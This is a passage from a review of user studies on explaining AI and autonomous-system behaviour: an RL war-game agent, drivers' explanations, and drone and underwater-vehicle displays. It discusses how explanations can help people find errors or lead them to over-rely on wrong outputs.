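People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found the work less demanding. But the two groups saw different models and different chart designs, so the result doesn't show that Shapley values themselves are harder to understand. In a later paper, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners or lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

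### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the same people could describe an agent's behaviour and predict it, and included a group that received no explanations. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had taken a course in AI. They watched a trained agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each of 14 decision points.

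All four groups of participants saw the game. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both the maps and the bars. The reward bars split the agent's predicted future score for each attack into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friendly units. At each decision, participants first predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received.

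At the end, the researchers asked everyone to describe how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The reward bars seem to have helped people notice that the agent was trying to maximise its score, since 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen them. The evidence for a specific benefit from saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

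The explanations did not consistently improve people's predictions of the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three others, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with no explanations was the most accurate.

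People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy, and that rule gave the right answer at one of these three decisions. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though most decisions had an eight-minute limit.

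This test is demanding because participants had to apply explanations of earlier moves to a new situation. Someone supervising an autonomous car must do the same in far less time. But the game was much simpler than driving, and it's unclear whether people would have learned to predict the agent after more than 14 decisions.

### The reasons drivers give

A list of features may also be hard to use because it differs from the explanations people usually give each other. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 35 experienced drivers, including five driving instructors, on a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. The drivers explained 2,050 events, such as slowing down or changing lanes. They gave some explanations during the drive and others afterwards, while watching a video of the event.

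The researchers recorded whether each explanation included something the driver had noticed, what it meant for the driving, and what might happen next. For example, a driver might notice an amber light, conclude that it is time to slow down, and worry that the car behind might not stop in time.

| Content of the explanation | During the drive (%) | After the drive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Something the driver noticed | 89.0 | 83.3 |
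| What it meant for the driving | 93.6 | 91.3 |
| What might happen next | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 59.1 | 58.6 |

A list of importance scores covers only the first kind of content. It can include the 20 m gap and how much it contributed to the braking, but not what the car ahead might do, which the braking controller never predicts. CEMA's simulated futures contain such predictions.

The share of explanations that mention what might happen next is uncertain. In a sample of 303 cases, one annotator found this content in 72% of explanations, another in 60% and a third in 13%. The first annotator labelled about 85% of the data alone. The researchers also asked drivers after the drive what could otherwise have happened. This question invites a prediction and may have raised the share, but the share was almost the same during the drive.

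About 9% of the events concerned something the driver did not do, such as not stopping. Passengers may also wonder why a vehicle did not do something. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, review an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which "why not" explanations improved understanding the most. They also describe a study in which people wanted explanations more for near-crashes and emergencies than for ordinary driving. This suggests that explaining every decision would give passengers a lot of text they don't want.

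*X-Blocks* analyses a larger collection of 16,392 driving explanations. Crowd workers wrote them after watching dashcam videos, so the reasons are an observer's interpretation of what the driver did. Most explanations follow a few simple patterns with a vehicle, an action and often a cause, such as a car that stops because the light is red. The median explanation is 13 words long, the same as in the Brisbane study, where drivers gave their explanations at the wheel.

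These patterns come naturally to speakers but usually have room for only one cause, which may not be the most useful form for listeners. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) compared styles of explanation for underwater vehicles in an online study with operators. Terse explanations that gave several possible reasons worked best. This may be because an operator can't see the vehicle and has to work out what it is doing from a few messages. Three short reasons give the operator alternatives if one is wrong, and the operator may be able to rule out two of them.

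People also explain actions by their purpose. Feature importance methods can't score a purpose, because it isn't one of the policy's inputs. The X-Blocks analysis doesn't show how common these explanations are, because it counts phrases like "to let the pedestrian cross" together with causes like a red light.

People can also assume that software has purposes it doesn't have. At one decision in the war game, 77% of participants wrongly predicted that the agent would attack an enemy tank, in some cases because the tank threatened a friendly unit. The agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead. Its training rewarded points, so protecting friendly units mattered only as far as it affected the expected score.

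Whether a purpose accurately explains a system's behaviour depends on how the system works. A route planner that compares the collision risk of several routes chooses one to avoid a collision. The braking controller only evaluates a formula, so "to avoid a collision" explains why its designers chose that formula. A passenger who takes the phrase as a description of the controller may expect it to swerve, which it can't do.

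### When the system is wrong

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examined this risk with a display for people supervising several search drones. The display showed a map, live video and a short explanation whenever a drone changed its behaviour. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one of five recorded missions, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In three of the missions, a drone reacted to something that wasn't there.

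| What the drones reported | Crowd workers aware of the drones' actions (%) | Correct answers about the mission (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One false sighting of a person | 87.5 | 23 |
| One correct report of mist | 100 | 62.5 |
| One correct and one false report, brief explanations | 64 | 39.5 |
| One correct and one false report, detailed explanations | 48 | 32 |
| Two correct reports | 70 | 49 |

In the first mission, most crowd workers knew what the drone was doing, but they correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the questions about the mission. Many had apparently accepted the report of a person, as had five of the seven people with drone experience. Knowing why the system acted did not help them see that the reason was false.

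Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because every mission included explanations. The missions also involved different events, and the video may have misled people. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video stream concerned the false sighting. In that mission, 81% of crowd workers had checked the stream or mentioned wanting to, so many may have tried to verify the report and failed.

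Brief explanations did better than detailed ones when two drones reported at once. This fits the findings about underwater vehicles, although each percentage comes from a small group. The display left out the details when a drone's confidence was high. In the third mission, a drone had high confidence in a false report of mist, so people saw only a brief explanation. Only two of the seven experienced people noticed the mistake. A rule like this reduces clutter, but it also leaves out evidence about the errors that the system is least likely to flag.

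Kaur and colleagues summarise an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that compared models whose workings people could see with models whose workings were hidden. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few features, but they were no more willing to follow its advice. Seeing too much of a model's workings could overload people with information and lead them to follow the model when it was wrong. The comparison makes this better evidence of harm than the drone study, though the experiment concerns displays of a whole model, which contain more than a short list of scores.

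There is also evidence that explanations help people find errors. The agent in the war game wrongly predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the reward bars. Participants without the bars had no direct way to see the flaw, but most of those with the bars missed it too. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite a 2015 driving experiment by Koo and colleagues, which found that explaining why the car acted was essential for maintaining good driving performance.

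These results are consistent with each other. An explanation can reveal an error if it includes something the reader can recognise as wrong or check against other evidence, and if the reader has time to do so. The participants in the war game had several minutes to study the reward bars. An operator who read that the marine vehicle was travelling, when it had begun its survey, had only a plausible sentence to go on and possibly no view of the vehicle. Readers can also disregard an obvious clue, as most of the data scientists did when they accepted the spike at age 38.

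The evidence of harm is strong enough that an engineer shouldn't assume an explanation will protect users from a wrong output. Most of these experiments took place between 2018 and 2021 and used charts, maps or templates. People who can ask a language model questions might find more errors, or they might accept more because the answers are fluent.

A single measure of decision quality can also hide increased reliance on wrong outputs. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are correct. The table gives invented results for supervisors with and without explanations. In it, accepting a wrong recommendation counts as ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

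| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Good decisions in total | 85 | 89 |
| Cost of the mistakes | 60 | 92 |

The explanations increase the number of good decisions from 85 to 89, but they also make the supervisors accept almost every wrong recommendation, and the total cost rises by half. If researchers report only the number of good decisions, the explanations look helpful. Researchers need to report acceptance of correct and wrong outputs separately, and the test must include enough wrong outputs to measure how often people accept them.

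Trust ratings have the same problem, because higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie showed people videos of robots failing to complete an inspection. Including the robot's history in the explanation increased trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate understanding of the robot, but only under some conditions. Since the robots had failed, an increase in trust alone would not have shown that the explanations helped.

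Training and demonstrations of a system's limitations can also bring people's trust into line with what it can do. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when an automated car clearly demonstrated its limitations. In another, trained drivers reacted faster than untrained drivers when they had to take control in an emergency, and their trust better matched the system's abilities. An engineer considering explanations for a safety purpose could therefore compare them with training as well as with no explanation.
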